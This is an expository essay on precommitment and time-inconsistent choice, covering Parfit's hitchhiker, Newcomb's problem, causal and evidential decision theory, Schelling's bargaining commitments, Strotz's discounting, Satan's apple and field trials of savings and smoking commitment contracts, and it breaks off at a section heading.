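# Precommitment and self-modification in rational choice: when binding oneself helps and whether an agent can refuse to update

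## Plans that are worth making but not worth carrying out

Precommitment, or binding, means doing something now that fixes what one will do later or makes it harder to change. A borrower who pledges a house does it, and so does a drinker who gives a friend the car keys. Binding can be useful for two reasons, even though removing options seems only to hurt a rational agent who will choose well later. The first is that people often choose badly when the time comes. The second, which is harder to dismiss, is that other people act today on what they expect of us tomorrow, and the act that would win them over may no longer serve a purpose when it falls due. A government that vows never to bargain with hostage-takers gives kidnappers less reason to take hostages. If they take some anyway, the vow has failed to deter them, and bargaining may save lives.

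Economists discuss such plans under the name "time inconsistency", and philosophers under "dynamic choice problems". Andreou's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) describes dynamic choice problems as series of choices that each seem to serve one's concerns well but together serve them badly.

### A ride out of the desert

The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and offers her a great reward if she takes him home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. The man is transparent, in that a blush or a tone of voice gives away every lie he attempts. He is also "never self-denying", which means he never does what he believes will be worse for him.

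A stranger will drive a man home from the desert only if he expects the man to pay him a reward afterward. Once the man is home, paying would only make him poorer, so he would not pay. He knows this, and because he cannot lie convincingly, the stranger knows it too and leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been someone who keeps promises at his own expense, he would have slept at home and paid the reward.

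An obvious objection is that the man could simply decide to keep his promise, since the decision would benefit him so much. Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To decide, the man must have stopped believing that he is never self-denying, and Parfit stipulates that he would stop believing this only if it had stopped being true. He can therefore decide to keep the promise only if his disposition has already changed. Parfit's target is the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. The man never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he ends up worse off as a result. Parfit does not count this as a refutation, because on the same theory the man ought to acquire a better disposition if he can, even one that will sometimes lead him to act irrationally.

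Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, retold the story in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a blog post about choice problems he could not yet solve. In his version, a traveller is dying of thirst when Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for reading facial expressions, drives up. Both are perfectly selfish, ideal game theorists. Ekman will drive the traveller to town if it is in his own interest, and asks whether the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine when they get there. The traveller realises that he will have no motive to pay once they are in town, but says yes anyway. Ekman sees that he is lying and leaves him to die.

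Some of Yudkowsky's changes to Parfit's case are minor: the traveller faces death rather than a night outdoors, and the driver is trained to spot insincerity, whereas Parfit's traveller gives himself away by blushing. More importantly, the driver is now openly selfish and will help only if he expects to be paid. Parfit asks what sort of person it would be good to be, and does not dispute that paying, once home, is worse for the one who pays. Yudkowsky instead asks what to do at the cash machine, and wants a theory on which paying is right even without an earlier precommitment. He was thinking about AI systems that can rewrite themselves. If such a system expected to meet drivers like this one, it would soon turn itself into one that pays, and he took this as a reason to reject the theory it started with.

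Most readers feel some inclination to pay, but this may have nothing to do with the theory of choice. People keep promises, and they feel they owe something to whoever saved their life. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that such moral overtones may sway people's verdicts on the case. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later wiki entry, Yudkowsky avoids the problem by granting that an honest person would pay and asking whether a purely selfish one would survive. His version raises the price to $1,000, and the driver does not want the bother of going to small claims court. For the case to test anything about rationality, the traveller must care only about his own life and money, and must expect no lawsuit or damage to his reputation.

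### Expected value, policies and updating

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Parfit's example, an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing some benefit B and a one in ten chance of bringing a loss twice as large. Its expected value is 0.9 × B − 0.1 × 2B, or 0.7B. "Value" means how much the agent wants the outcome (philosophers usually say "utility"), and in most of these puzzles it can be measured in money.

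An agent can weigh single acts in this way, or it can weigh policies. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "If I am in town, pay; if I am still in the desert, keep walking." The agent can adopt a policy before knowing which observation it will make.

The probabilities an agent holds before a given observation are its *prior*. When the observation arrives, the orthodox way to revise them is *conditionalization*, or updating: the new probability of a claim H is the old probability of H given the evidence E, which is

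P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose half of the travellers who promise the driver money do pay, and that 90% of those who will pay look steady while promising, compared with 20% of those who will not. Out of 100 travellers, 45 look steady and will pay, and 10 look steady and will not. A driver who sees a steady face should raise her estimate that the traveller will pay from 50% to 45/55, or about 82%. If faces revealed nothing about who will pay, her estimate would stay at 50%.

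The traveller also updates, and this causes the problem. Judged *ex ante*, from his prior while he is still stranded beside the broken-down car, the policy of paying in town is worth having because it gets him the ride. Once he reaches town, the probability that he has escaped the desert is 1 whether or not he pays, so the only difference between paying and not paying is the money. His preferences have not changed during the ride. He still cares about his life first and his money second.

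### Two theories of choice, and where they part

How should an agent work out the expected value of an act when somebody else has predicted it? There are two main answers. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, presents them as two ways to fill in one formula, in which each possible outcome gets a weight that depends on the act. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) takes the weight to be an ordinary conditional probability:

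V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s).

Here a is the act, s runs over the ways the world might be, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a when s holds. V(a) measures how good the news would be that one does a. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses instead the probability that s would hold if one were to do a:

U(a) = Σ P(if a were done, s would hold) × u(a, s).

U(a) measures what the act is expected to cause. This usually agrees with the act's value as news. For example, studying is good news about an exam because it helps the student do better.

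A plan may be worth making but not worth carrying out in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. If the predictor foresaw the agent taking only the opaque box, that box contains $1,000,000; otherwise it is empty. The agent knows all of this except what the opaque box contains.

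| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. With these payoffs, it takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the box or it is not, and that nothing it does now can change the probability q that the money is there. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. The second is $1,000 more for every q, so the agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

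The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave richer, as both sides expect. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality, so irrational people do well. Meacham finds this reply weak because it shows only that causal decision theorists can hold their position without contradiction, which nobody had denied, and gives evidential decision theorists no reason to change their minds. CDT has better support in more realistic cases with the same structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Suppose a medical condition and a pleasant habit have a common cause, but neither causes the other. Giving up the habit would be evidence of better health but would not improve it. Here the evidential reasoning looks confused, at least if the agent believes the correlation holds for its own choice.

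Newcomb's problem resembles Parfit's hitchhiker in that someone rewards an agent for what it is going to do, but the two differ in timing, which matters for binding. Newcomb's predictor has finished before the agent starts to deliberate, so a CDT agent who promises at that point to take one box changes nothing. The driver has not yet decided, so anything the traveller does now to make payment certain will *cause* the rescue, and a CDT agent would do it. *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality* (Barnes 1997), which already uses the name "Parfit's hitchhiker", also distinguishes the two puzzles, calling Newcomb's a "behaviour game" and the hitchhiker a "disposition game".

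The second difference is in what the agent knows. EDT's advantage with the opaque box depends on the agent not knowing what is in it, whereas a traveller who has reached town knows he has been rescued. According to Arbital, CDT and EDT agents would both keep the money then, the CDT agent because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, and the EDT agent because paying would give him no new evidence of a rescue he already knows about. Neither can honestly promise beforehand to pay, so both die in the desert.

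### Three ways to plan ahead

Whatever theory an agent uses to compare acts, it also needs a way to handle later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes naive, sophisticated and resolute choice, and introduces them with the example of Ulysses, who would most like to sail past the Sirens unrestrained and get home. He knows that if he is unrestrained, he will hear the song, change his mind and stay forever. If he has the crew tie him to the mast, he will get home but suffer some humiliation.

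A *naive* chooser treats every path through the decision as open and starts on the one that looks best now. Naive Ulysses does not have himself tied to the mast, and he never gets home. A naive traveller in the desert chooses "ride to town, then pay" and promises to do it, without asking whether he will still want to pay once he reaches the cash machine, which he will not. His fate depends on whether the driver can only detect lies or can foresee conduct, a detail that is easy to miss in Yudkowsky's telling. A driver who can only detect lies gives him the ride, because he sincerely believes his promise, and is never paid. A driver who can foresee conduct leaves him behind. Parfit rules out this sincere mistake by stipulating that the man believes himself trustworthy only if he is. Arbital's driver makes it less likely by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller has really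 thought through what he will do.

A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards, predicting what he will choose at each later point, ruling out the plans he would abandon, and taking the best of those left. Ulysses reasons this way when he asks for the ropes. The sophisticated traveller foresees that he would keep the money, so he rules out "ride, then pay" and finds that none of the plans he would carry out gets him to town. If he can leave the driver his watch as security, and it is worth more to him than the fare, he does so because he will then want to pay. If he has nothing like that to leave, he dies even though he understands his situation perfectly.

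A *resolute* chooser carries out a plan because he adopted it as the best one, even if another act now looks better. The resolute traveller decides in the desert to pay, gets the ride, and pays. He doesn't need to leave a watch as security, so he does better than the sophisticated traveller who leaves one, if doing so is any trouble at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours sophisticated choice because it questions whether resolute choice makes sense as a description of *choosing*. If the traveller at the cash machine prefers, all things considered, to keep his $1,000, it is unclear what it would mean for him to choose otherwise. He might put some value on honouring his plans, but then that value belongs in the description of the outcomes, and he is doing what he prefers after all. Or the matter may have been settled back in the desert, so that he no longer has a choice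 in town and the story has described his situation wrongly. The entry associates resolute choice chiefly with Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, who used it to defend preferences that violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

The objection has force, but it is weaker against the traveller than against Ulysses. The song gives Ulysses new desires, and the entry says that such a change takes him outside the conditions under which resolute and sophisticated choice differ. The traveller would be keeping to a plan he made with the same desires he has now, and his only temptation to abandon it would be that it has already worked.

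### Two questions

The desert case first raises the practical question of when binding helps. Someone who faces such a driver, or who is designing an agent that will, has to ask whether the benefits of binding outweigh its drawbacks, what could do the binding (a pledge, a penalty, a bare intention, a change of character), and how broad a commitment to make. A traveller who binds himself to pay this driver for this ride has taken on very little, but one who binds himself to pay whoever would have helped him, had they expected payment, may have taken on far more than he can foresee.

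The second question is whether a rational agent may decline to let evidence change its choice. An agent can do this while still believing the evidence. The traveller who pays in town has no doubt that he is safe, and his beliefs may have changed exactly as conditionalization requires. A well-known argument supports changing beliefs in that way. Brian Skyrms argued in 1993 that an agent who plans to revise its beliefs by any other rule will bring a sure loss on itself in some contrived series of choices. But his argument assumes a sophisticated chooser, so it cannot by itself settle whether the traveller may keep to a plan he made before he knew he was safe.

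An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best given its prior, even when later observations make another act look better. Paying the driver is rational in itself under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. To a causal or evidential decision theorist, it looks like giving away $1,000 for a ride the agent has already had.

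## Working out whether binding would pay

A causal decision theorist stranded in the desert would gladly bind himself to pay, and he can calculate how much the binding is worth to him. He compares what would happen with and without it, valuing both outcomes from his position in the desert, so the result doesn't depend on what he thinks a rational agent should do at the cash machine.

### The calculation

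1. Draw the decision tree. It should show every point at which the agent or somebody else chooses, every chance event that matters, and how much the agent now values each ending.
2. Value the best plan from the start, as if the agent could settle all its later choices today. If other people will foresee the plan, include their responses to it.
3. Find what the unbound agent will do by backward induction, the sophisticated chooser's method of starting from the last choices in the tree. Then value the path that remains, using today's preferences and probabilities.
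4. Subtract the second value from the first.

The difference is the most that binding could be worth. If the agent would carry out the best plan anyway, the difference is zero and binding is a waste of effort. Otherwise binding pays if

value of best plan − value of unbound conduct > cost of binding + expected loss from rigidity.

The last term covers circumstances in which the agent would rightly have changed course. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each circumstance by how much worse the bound act is than the act the agent would have wanted there, then adding up the results. A change of course is right, by the agent's standards at the start, if the agent would have written it into the plan as an exception. Ulysses might well have written an exception for a sinking ship, but he would not have written one for a very beautiful song. The best plan would let him act if the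 ship were sinking, but the ropes would still hold him, so the chance of a shipwreck counts against using them.

### The rescue in numbers

Let death in the desert count as 0, the traveller's life as V and the payment as c, and let the driver judge correctly with probability p whether he will pay. Backward induction starts in town, where an unbound traveller keeps the money. The driver will take such a man only if she misjudges him, so he expects (1 − p)V. A traveller who has bound himself to pay gets the ride if she judges him correctly, and expects p(V − c). The difference is

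p(V − c) − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V − pc,

so a binding that costs nothing to arrange pays when (2p − 1)V > pc. With the stakes in *Functional Decision Theory*, a life worth $1,000,000 and a payment of $1,000, the driver has to be right more than about 50.025% of the time.

| Driver's accuracy | Payer expects | Non-payer expects | Binding is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 | −$500 |
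| 70% | $699,300 | $300,000 | $399,300 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 | $979,010 |

Yudkowsky and Soares assume a driver who is right 99% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) lowers the figure to 70% and still finds that paying does better. It calculates an expected value of −$700,000 for the non-payer. This matches the table if death is counted as a loss of $1,000,000 rather than survival as a gain.

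The threshold is about 50.025%, compared with the 50.05% at which one-boxing starts to pay in Newcomb's problem. It is lower because the traveller hands over the $1,000 only if he gets the ride, whereas a one-boxer gives it up whatever the predictor has done.

These thresholds are low, but p is harder to estimate than it looks. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that a predictor's accuracy may depend on what people believe about it. If people are told that the predictor is right 70% of the time, they might behave in a way that allows at most 65%; if they are told 65%, they might behave in a way that allows only 60%, and so on down to 50%. The paper considers it quite likely that some figure above the threshold is stable. Still, the relevant p for a traveller is the driver's accuracy about people who know what he knows, and her record with people who had never thought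 about the problem may be a poor guide to it.

A single p also assumes that the driver is as good at recognising honest travellers as dishonest ones. Suppose instead that she takes a traveller who has bound himself with probability a, and one who has not with probability b. Binding then pays when

(a − b)V > ac.

If she judges travellers by how steady their faces look, with a at 90% and b at 20%, the left side is $700,000 and the right side is $900. The result depends on how differently she treats payers and non-payers. A driver who took 99% of both would give nobody a selfish reason to bind himself.

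A binding that the driver cannot detect therefore gains the traveller nothing. Suppose that before the trip he signed an enforceable contract to pay any rescuer $1,000, but the only copy is in a drawer at home and nothing in his face or manner reveals it. He will certainly pay, but the driver takes him just as often as she would without the contract, so a = b and the left side is zero. If she takes half of the people she meets, the contract costs him $500 on average. The binding helps only if it affects the driver's judgement before she decides, either through something she can see or by changing how he comes across.

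### Tastes that will change

The traveller wants the same things in town as he did in the desert. An unbound agent can also depart from the best plan because its preferences will have changed by the time it has to act, even if nobody is watching.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best spending plan he can today will keep to it if his means and desires turn out as he expected. In general he will not. People give less weight to a pleasure the further off it is, and that weight changes as the date approaches. The plan stays best only if each period of delay reduces the weight by the same percentage, so that a pleasure t periods away has weight kᵗ for some constant k. In 1957, a person who discounts this way weighs 1957 against 1958 as he did in 1956. Strotz supposed that most people are instead born giving extra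 weight to whatever is close.

In a simple version of that pattern, with illustrative numbers, a person counts everything that does not happen today at half its value (a "present bias" of 0.5). Suppose he can do a task that takes effort worth −6 tomorrow and brings a reward worth 10 the day after. Today he values the task at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so he plans to do it. Tomorrow the effort will be immediate and the reward still a day away, so he will value it at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1. Backward induction therefore predicts that he will skip it. Since he values doing the task at 2 today and skipping it at 0, he should be willing to give up anything less than 2 today to make sure that he does it.

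Now suppose there is a probability q that he wakes up ill, in which case the task would cost him 20. Doing it then is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 by today's weights, so the best plan is to do the task only if he is well. That plan is worth 2(1 − q), and his unbound conduct is still worth 0. If the only available binding forces him to do the task in sickness and in health, it pays when

2(1 − q) > cost + 5q.

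If binding himself involves no loss today, it is worth doing when the chance of illness is below two in seven, or about 29%. If it involves a loss of 0.5 today, the chance must be below about 21%.

Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and because they will pay to keep their options open. Some people do bind themselves. Strotz's examples included savers who join Christmas clubs at poor rates of interest, and himself, since he took his salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. Someone who cannot bind himself, or finds it too risky, can fall back on sophisticated choice, which Strotz called "consistent planning".

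This kind of case raises a difficulty that the rescue does not, because the calculation uses today's weights and the person who has to do the task tomorrow will disagree with the result. Strotz doubted that there is a neutral way to decide whose view should win, because he regarded a person over time as a series of individuals whose interests nobody can easily compare. In practice, he trusted people to divide things well among future dates as long as none of those dates was near. In the example, an observer who counts all three days equally would value the task at 10 − 6 = 4 and side with today's plan. The same observer might object to a man who takes out a loan to pay for a party tonight. Strotz counted buying on credit as precommitment too. A binding of this kind can pass the test and still be bad for the person over his whole life, because it serves the bias that binding was supposed to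 correct.

### Other people who see it coming

When the gap comes from other people's expectations, the agent's tastes can stay fixed. The desert rescue is an example, as are most of the cases the economist Thomas Schelling discussed in his work on commitment. His idea was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then observed it for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

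The central example in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer would like to pay only $16,000. He can say that this is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 for a house worth $20,000, so he would walk away. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller has to accept $16,000 if he prefers that to no sale.

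Schelling does not say what the two would have agreed on without the bet. If it would have been $18,000, the unbound buyer gains $2,000 and the bound buyer $4,000. But the buyer may be wrong about how far the seller can go. Let q be the probability that the seller would sooner keep the house than take less than $17,000, and suppose that the unbound price would have been $18,000 in that case too. The best plan is to insist on $16,000 with a seller who can accept it and settle at $18,000 with one who cannot. It beats unbound bargaining by $2,000 × (1 − q). The bet makes no such distinction, and with a stubborn seller it loses the buyer a purchase that would have gained him $2,000. Leaving aside the cost of arranging it, the bet pays if

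$2,000 × (1 − q) > $2,000 × q,

that is, if the seller is more likely than not to be able to give way. This is a much stiffer condition than the traveller's, because the buyer already had a decent outcome to lose.

The bet can also fail in other ways. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave him with nothing from the bet. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing, as with the contract in the drawer. And if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Dutta (2024) turned Schelling's theory into a formal model in which backing down carries a penalty. In the model, bargainers either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and concede after a delay, incurring the penalty.

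Threats need a different sum from promises. Someone whose promise works has to keep it, so the traveller's $1,000 appears in the calculation precisely when binding succeeds. Someone whose threat works never has to carry it out. Suppose that a neighbour's encroachment would do damage D, that retaliating would cost the victim a further F, and that the neighbour encroaches with probability u if the victim has not bound himself to retaliate and with probability b if he has. Binding pays when

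uD > b(D + F).

Suppose an undeterred neighbour is certain to encroach, encroachment does 10 in damage, and the agent would lose another 40 by retaliating. Binding itself to retaliate is then worthwhile only if this brings the chance of encroachment below one in five. If the threat might fail, the agent has to count the loss from carrying it out, which may be enormous. Schelling's remark that a deterrent threat can hardly be too large, unless its size makes it hard to believe, is true of a threat that never fails, because such a threat is never carried out.

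Governments face the problem with their own citizens. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses are there, the government will find it best to protect them with dams and levees.

### Offers without end

Binding can help even an agent whose tastes never change and whose conduct nobody tries to predict. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) showed this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a story called "Satan's Apple". Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating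 as much apple as possible.

Meacham assigns a value of 1/2 to the first piece, which is half the apple, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion is worth −10. If Eve takes the first n pieces and stops, she ends up with 1 − 1/2ⁿ, but if she takes them all, she is expelled and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

Eve has no best plan, because for any finite number of pieces she would do better with one more. But she can get as close to 1 as she likes, and a plan to take only the first ten pieces is worth more than 0.999. She also can't use backward induction to predict what she would do unbound, since there is no last offer to start from. Instead, she can consider each offer while holding her other choices fixed. If she is going to take finitely many of the other pieces, taking this one gives her more apple and does no harm. If she is going to take infinitely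 many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the apple. Taking the piece is better either way, so an Eve who reasons like this takes every piece and ends up with −9. Binding herself to stop after ten pieces is therefore worth almost 10 to her.

The problem depends on there being infinitely many pieces. If Satan had cut the apple into a hundred pieces and banished Eve only for taking all of them, she would take ninety-nine and refuse the last, with no need to bind herself. In the infinite case, no single piece is the one that gets her expelled. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* attributes the problem to a jump in value at infinity. The values of taking one, two, three or more pieces rise towards 1, but taking every piece, the limit of that sequence of choices, is worth far less than 1.

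Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve cannot simply decide at the outset to take a million pieces and stop. If she can still reconsider, she will have a good reason to do so when the next piece arrives, since it offers more apple at no extra risk. Their argument depends on Eve being certain that what she does now has no influence on what she does later. If she believed that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. To make the harsher case easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece on Eve's behalf and wants only what is best for her. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so the only way he can help her is to tell her to take piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might answer that if the advisers think alike,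 his refusal would be a sign that the others refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they do not accept that as a reason to refuse.

Eve's binding also has to be far more reliable than the traveller's. If he has a 1% chance of breaking his promise, he loses little. Suppose Eve binds herself to refuse every piece after the tenth, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. Over infinitely many offers, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1, so her binding achieves nothing.

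Nobody will ever receive infinitely many offers, so the case offers little practical advice. It does show that an agent can need to bind itself even if it is neither weak-willed nor predictable to others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent can be perfectly rational throughout and still come to ruin because it cannot bind itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such a result should count against the theory that Eve follows.

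The agent's own updating is a fourth possible cause of the gap, even when the agent's tastes are stable and it faces only a few choices.

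## Binding by outside means: removing options and attaching penalties

The most secure way to bind someone is with an outside device. Andreou explains in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that such devices make it impossible to abandon a course of action or attach an extreme penalty to doing so. These devices can hold even someone who has completely changed their mind, because they work without that person's continued agreement. People can remove an option, stake money on keeping to the plan, or hand the decision to someone else.

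### Ropes, stakes and delegates

Ulysses bound himself by removing an option. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster made him the model of self-binding, as someone who knows that he will not be rational later and plans for it. On Elster's account, binding has to set off some causal process in the outside world, so merely making a decision does not count. In Homer's story, Ulysses cannot untie the ropes himself, and everyone on deck can see that he cannot leave. The crew could untie him, but they have orders to ignore him if he asks, and the wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song or his arguments.

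Removing options works best for preventing actions. The ropes kept Ulysses away from the Sirens, but they could not have made him row. To make someone act, a device has to block every way of not acting, and there are usually too many to block.

Staking money leaves the option open but puts a price on it, as the house buyer's $5,000 bet does in Schelling's example. The stake works if somebody will collect it and if it is larger than what the person thinks, when the time comes, he will gain by breaking the commitment. An onlooker can read the contract but still has to judge how large that gain will seem to him. If the stranded traveller stakes $500 on paying a $1,000 fare, he will still be $500 better off not paying, and a driver who works this out will leave him behind.

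He could instead hand over the decision by giving the driver his bank card and PIN. She wants the money, so she will certainly withdraw it. She can see that she has the card, though she cannot check the PIN in the desert. Andreou discusses a more controversial arrangement, the "Ulysses contract", in which someone instructs others in advance to override what he says later. It comes up mostly in discussions of mental illness, where a patient who is well might ask his doctors to treat him during his next episode even if he refuses.

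A delegate has to follow the earlier instructions even when the person who gave them asks, perhaps sensibly, for something else. But a delegate can also use judgement, which reduces the expected loss from rigidity. For example, the crew could cut Ulysses loose if the ship were sinking. This discretion also makes it harder for outsiders to be sure what will happen.

### Trials with savers and smokers

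The best-known field trials test binding against temptation. None includes anyone like the driver, who rewards people for what she predicts they will do. John (2015), in a draft of *When Commitment Fails*, explicitly excludes commitments people make to influence others. The trials are therefore evidence about whether commitment devices hold people to their plans and whether people choose them well, but not about how a predictor would respond.

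In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. The bank offered 710 of them an account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only added benefit, and 202 people (28%) opened one. The contract allowed early withdrawals for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moving away, if the client could provide proof such as a hospital bill. Most of the 202 also bought a locked money box whose only key stayed at the bank, though the box was easy to break open.

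After a year, people who had received the offer, including those who declined it, had added 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings than the control group, or about 80% of what they had started with. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A third group had received the same visit encouraging them to save, but no offer of a locked account. The difference in average savings between this group and the people with the offer could easily have been chance. The offer compared better on a cruder measure, whether people had increased their savings at all. People with the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have done so than people who had only had the visit.

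Half of the locked accounts still held only the opening deposit. Six of the 62 clients who had locked their money until it reached a target amount met that target. The lock could keep money in the account but not make anyone add to it. The bank also offered automatic transfers, which would have solved this problem, but only two of the 202 clients accepted, and many said they rarely used the account the money would have come from. Still, the lock seems to have suited some people. Clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year.

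Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested whether putting money at stake helps people quit smoking, using 2,000 smokers on the same island. A bank offered 781 of them a contract to pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 83 people (11%) signed. In a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9% to 15% passed. The ranges depend on how one counts people who did not take the test.

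That is a large effect for a smoking treatment, but the stakes may not explain all of it. In the largest of the trial's three waves, the published pass rates imply that nine signers passed the later test, and that everyone offered the contract, taken together, had about 16 more passes than the control group's rate would predict. Some of the extra passes must therefore have come from people who turned the contract down, either by chance or because the offer itself prompted them to try.

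Two thirds of the signers failed the six-month test and lost their money. They had staked 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Clients paid in gradually, and someone who had gone back to smoking had good reason to stop paying, so this difference doesn't show that larger stakes would have helped them quit.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tried to fix the main weakness of the locked account by getting people to commit to deposits. The trial gave 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines a savings plan and a free ordinary account. A bank offered half of them an account with fixed regular deposits and a penalty for default, which they set themselves and which went to charity. It offered another quarter the kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had studied. Of the people offered each account, 27% accepted the deposit contract and 42% accepted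 the lock. By the date each person was saving for, about 130 days later on average, the control group had saved 27 pesos. The offer of the deposit contract had raised savings by 429 pesos over the control group, and the offer of the lock had raised them by 148.

On average, committing people to deposits worked about three times as well as locking up their money. But 55% of those who signed the deposit contract defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the client opened the account, and most of the other clients completed their plan in full. John takes this as evidence that bad luck was not the main cause, since illness and lost work would have interrupted people at every stage.

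John also collected results from other trials, some of which appear here with those already described.

| Commitment | Signed up | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it | Savings stay locked |
| Regular deposits (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| Quitting smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed at six months | All the money deposited |
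| Prepaid check-ups for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% attended at least one | Fees already paid |
| Bets on losing weight | Bettors only | 20% won | $143 on average |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% kept it | $58 on average |

People who fail to follow through are not always worse off for having signed. Several of the smokers who failed said they had cut down. But people who fail and change nothing just lose money.

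### Why a weak penalty is worse than none

In John's 2015 draft, 80% of the savers with a deposit contract had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. The draft includes a model of why people might do this and then default. The man from the previous section, who counts anything that is not immediate at half its value, can illustrate the model. When the time comes to do his task, he will be 1 short of wanting to do it, because he counts the effort as 6 and the later reward of 10 as only 5.

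An immediate penalty will get him to do the task only if it is greater than 1. He does the task and avoids the penalty if he sets it at 2, but skips the task and incurs the penalty if he sets it at 0.9. Until the penalty is large enough to get him to do the task, raising it only makes him worse off.

In general, if the effort is e, the reward is r and he gives later rewards a weight of β, the smallest penalty that works is

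e − βr.

Now suppose he knows he has a problem but underestimates it, believing his β is 0.58 when it is 0.5. He calculates that he will be only 0.2 short and sets a penalty of 0.3 to be safe, but this is too small to make him do the task. If he had believed his β was above 0.6, he would have expected to do the task unaided and would not have signed a contract. So weak contracts attract and harm people who are partly aware of their weakness.

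He could set an enormous penalty to be sure, but then he would have to pay it if he fell ill. In John's model, this risk leads people to choose the smallest penalty they think will work, which leaves no margin for misjudging themselves. It also keeps some of the most self-aware people from signing up, because they can see how large an effective penalty would have to be. The trial's results fit the model. Among people with similar time inconsistency, those more aware of it were less likely to sign up, and those who did sign up chose higher penalties and defaulted less. These are correlations with a new survey measure of self-awareness, so they support the explanation but don't establish it.

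A penalty should be well above what one would pay to get out of the task on an ordinary bad day. Anyone unwilling to risk that much should choose an easier target or not sign. In John's review, the notable exception to poor follow-through was a 2015 trial by Kaur and colleagues, in which participants faced large stakes they had not chosen and set themselves cautious targets.

### Whether signing up shows self-knowledge

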